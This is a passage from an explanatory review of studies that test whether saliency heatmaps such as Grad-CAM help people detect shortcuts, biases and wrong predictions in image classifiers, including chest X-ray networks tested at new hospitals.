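Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case in which Grad-CAM helped. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% of the test set right. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had classified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers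 added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose to 90%, and in the examples they show, the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The maps gave the researchers reason to suspect that the network relied on faces, but a highlighted face doesn't show whether the network responded to gender, age or glasses. The network's mistakes suggested that it was using gender, and the image counts explained why it would have learned to do so. In the search results, a rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses, an average of 85.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class, it would have been right only half the time.

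Counting the pictures or sorting the mistakes by gender would have revealed the problem without a heatmap. The maps helped by prompting the researchers to look. We can't tell from this case how often maps do this, because nobody tried to diagnose the same network without them. The rise in accuracy measures the benefit of rebalancing the pictures, not the benefit of the maps.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

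A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people notice a shortcut they don't know about. The researchers asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on an artificial signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures of one breed. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about such signals but not the other.

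The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the pixel gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, so the study is only indirect evidence about Grad-CAM and attention maps. Other participants saw either concept scores, which measure how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user names, or the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

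| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw heatmaps were more hesitant about the faulty network, with a median response of 3, the middle of the scale, instead of 4. The warning didn't lower their median further. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the network.

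Adebayo and colleagues also tested the maps without human participants. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, and added a hospital's "MGH" tag to the training pictures of the pre-puberty age group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other pictures changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical. Plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for networks that did not, so a viewer could easily conclude that a network relied on the tag when it did not. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps of networks that relied on it scored only 0.21.

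Binder and colleagues showed that SSIM has weaknesses as a measure of noisy maps, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. A map can highlight a tag because it is a small object, but blur is a property of a large area. The user also needs to choose a picture that contains the tag, and someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to look for one.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure how well they do so. A good score would show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not that people would notice it.

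The same distinction between objects and image properties matters in hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes earlier research on networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays by using side markers, written annotations and image borders. Adebayo and colleagues list that research among the successes of explanation methods. They also mention a network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner. A scanner can affect contrast or noise across the whole picture, including the hip. A heatmap could then lie on the bone, where a doctor would expect it, even though the network had used the scanner's effect on those pixels.

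### Predicting a network's answers

If a heatmap helps someone understand a network, they should be able to predict the network's answers to new pictures. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones, and did this three times. Some participants saw heatmaps while studying but never during the test, so they had to learn a rule rather than read the answer off the map. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas and didn't depend on the network.

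In the first task, a network used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the final round.

| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the network | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
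| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM was the most useful of the six methods on images of huskies and wolves. Its advantage on images of leaves was not statistically significant, though three methods based on pixel gradients did help. None of the six helped on images of foxes.

The first result seems to contradict the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The kind of heatmap can't fully explain the difference, because SmoothGrad also helped people predict the husky network's answers. The task probably mattered more. The network had misclassified half of the pictures that Colin and colleagues showed, so participants could see that the animal didn't explain the network's answers. Participants also had a specific question to answer, and the shortcut covered a large, easily recognised part of the picture.

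Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed for the foxes because they show where the network found evidence but not what it found. This should matter most when the highlighted regions of the two classes look alike, so the researchers measured that similarity and found that the maps helped less when it was higher. With only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could also explain this.

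The researchers also compared usefulness with deletion scores, a common measure of faithfulness, and found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one. A good deletion score is therefore little reason to expect a method to help people. A method that helps people with one network may also misrepresent another.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People often see a single prediction and have to decide whether to believe it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 950 online participants, 50 for each combination of method and task. In one task, participants saw a picture with one Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw maps for four classes and picked the map for the true class and the one for the class the network had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't answer just by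 recognising the object. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second.

| Participants' answer | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the true class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's prediction | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

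Participants believed most wrong predictions, and for birds they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. But no group judged the predictions without maps, so the study can't show that the maps increased trust, and people may tend to answer "correct" whatever they see.

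When the network misclassified a bird, participants identified its prediction more than half the time, but they did no better than chance at finding the true class. The maps therefore gave them almost no help in judging whether the network was right. Grad-CAM may not be at fault, because the network may have strong evidence for the wrong species, and a faithful map will show that evidence clearly.

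Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a network without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Explanations also appealed to crowd workers in the original Grad-CAM paper's studies, but those workers weren't asked to identify wrong predictions.

### Agreement with radiologists

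Medical studies often compare heatmaps with doctors' markings, which tests localization and plausibility, not faithfulness.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how well experts agree. The researchers included only X-rays in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so its misses didn't lower the maps' scores.

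Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its average overlap with the reference across findings was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower, and was generally wider for small findings and those with complex shapes. Grad-CAM had greater overlap than the second group for two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where it was 56.1% higher. Radiologists' outlines vary, so they are not a perfect standard even for location.

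The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, shows why agreement is different from faithfulness. The network detected them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect, but the map's brightest point lay on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have relied on something else in the pictures, or it may have used the device while Grad-CAM's coarse grid missed a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the map is responsible for poor localization.

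Good agreement between heatmaps and where experts look is just as ambiguous. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compared heatmaps with eye-tracking records of radiologists reading chest X-rays. A network with attention gates produced the maps that best matched where the radiologists had looked. This makes the maps plausible, but they may not show which parts of the image the network relied on.

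Evidence of how heatmaps affect clinicians' decisions is scarcer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review, found 14 suitable studies of explanation methods for breast X-rays. Five assessed only whether the explanations looked plausible, and none measured their effect on the people reading the scans or on clinical work.

### Checking predictions at a new hospital

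A network often makes different mistakes at a new hospital, so a warning about individual predictions would be especially useful there. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can give such a warning in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They cite a randomised study in which explanations didn't offset the harm that a systematically biased network did to clinicians' decisions. Their own study automated a simple check that a reader might make, whether the map lies on the chest, and involved no human readers.

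A DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 were trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM's brightest point lay inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the ViT. The rate for radiologists was 88.8%.

For the automated check, the researchers divided the share of the map's brightness inside the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covers. A ratio of 1 means the map is no more concentrated on the chest than a uniform map. They compared this ratio with the network's margin, which is how far the class score lies from the threshold for reporting a finding. The last two columns of the table show the chance that a randomly chosen correct report from the DenseNet had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means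 the value does not help distinguish correct reports from wrong ones.

| Hospital | Reports that were wrong | Map's concentration on the chest | Network's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The maps helped identify wrong reports only in Hanoi, and even there the margin worked better. Keeping the half of the Hanoi reports with the largest margins reduced the share of wrong ones from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

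Combining the map with measures of the network's confidence didn't help either. Chapagai and colleagues fitted such a combination at the NIH, and in it a more concentrated map counted slightly against a report. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were a sign that a report was correct, so adding the map made the detector worse there. A hospital that learned from experience which maps to distrust could be misled if its network or patients changed.

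The study shows that a map highlighting a plausible general area is weak evidence that the network is right. It doesn't prove that maps are useless to experts, because a radiologist might notice problems that the study's measure doesn't capture, such as a map that highlights the wrong part of a lung.

### Few human tests of attention maps

None of these studies tested whether attention maps help people find more errors. Chapagai and colleagues tested a vision transformer, but used Grad-CAM and two other methods rather than its attention weights. Pathology studies, like the gaze study, usually compare attention with experts' annotations.

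*Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* (2022) includes what it calls a usability study of class-token attention maps. Two radiologists had 90 seconds per image to draw a box around the relevant area in each of ten randomly chosen X-rays, and the researchers compared the boxes with the maps. This tested whether the maps matched expert opinion. It didn't test whether they help people find errors, and there were no disputed predictions to examine, because the radiologists agreed with the network's classification in all ten cases.

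The results for Grad-CAM don't directly apply to plain attention maps. These maps are the same for every class, so the four-map task in *HIVE* would show four identical pictures. Attention maps might still help someone notice that a network attends to a hospital tag, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Common mistakes in reading heatmaps

A heatmap on the right organ does not prove that the network reasoned correctly, though people often treat it as proof. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the DenseNet's maps were typically about 1.6 times as concentrated on the chest as a uniform map, whether its reports were correct or wrong. It is also risky to infer faulty reasoning from a map on the wrong area, since Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted the heart and body wall in some CT scans.

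Another mistake is to rely on attractive examples. Grad-CAM's brightest point missed most of the Stanford findings on the transformer, but a researcher with 100 such findings would still have about 38 successes to choose from for a figure. Choosing examples at random or by a fixed rule avoids this. Chapagai and colleagues illustrated their method with a correct report whose map was closest to the median for correct NIH reports. Readers who want to find errors also need to see typical maps for wrong predictions.

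People also often look only at the map for the predicted class, so they can miss a shortcut associated with another class. Suppose a bone-age network associates the hospital tag with "pre-puberty" but correctly classifies a tagged X-ray of a teenager's hand as "late puberty". The map for "late puberty" may leave the tag dark, but the map for "pre-puberty" would show that the tag raised the score for that class. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing the map for the class linked to the suspected shortcut.

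Missed diseases cause a similar problem, because software that explains only reported findings produces no map for a finding the network missed. Chapagai and colleagues computed maps for unreported findings too. In Hanoi, about 78% of the time, the DenseNet's map was more concentrated for a finding it had missed than for one that was truly absent. The network's margin already captured most of this information. But when the researchers refitted the detector with labels from each new hospital, adding the maps modestly improved the detection of missed findings for both networks at Stanford and for the DenseNet in Hanoi.
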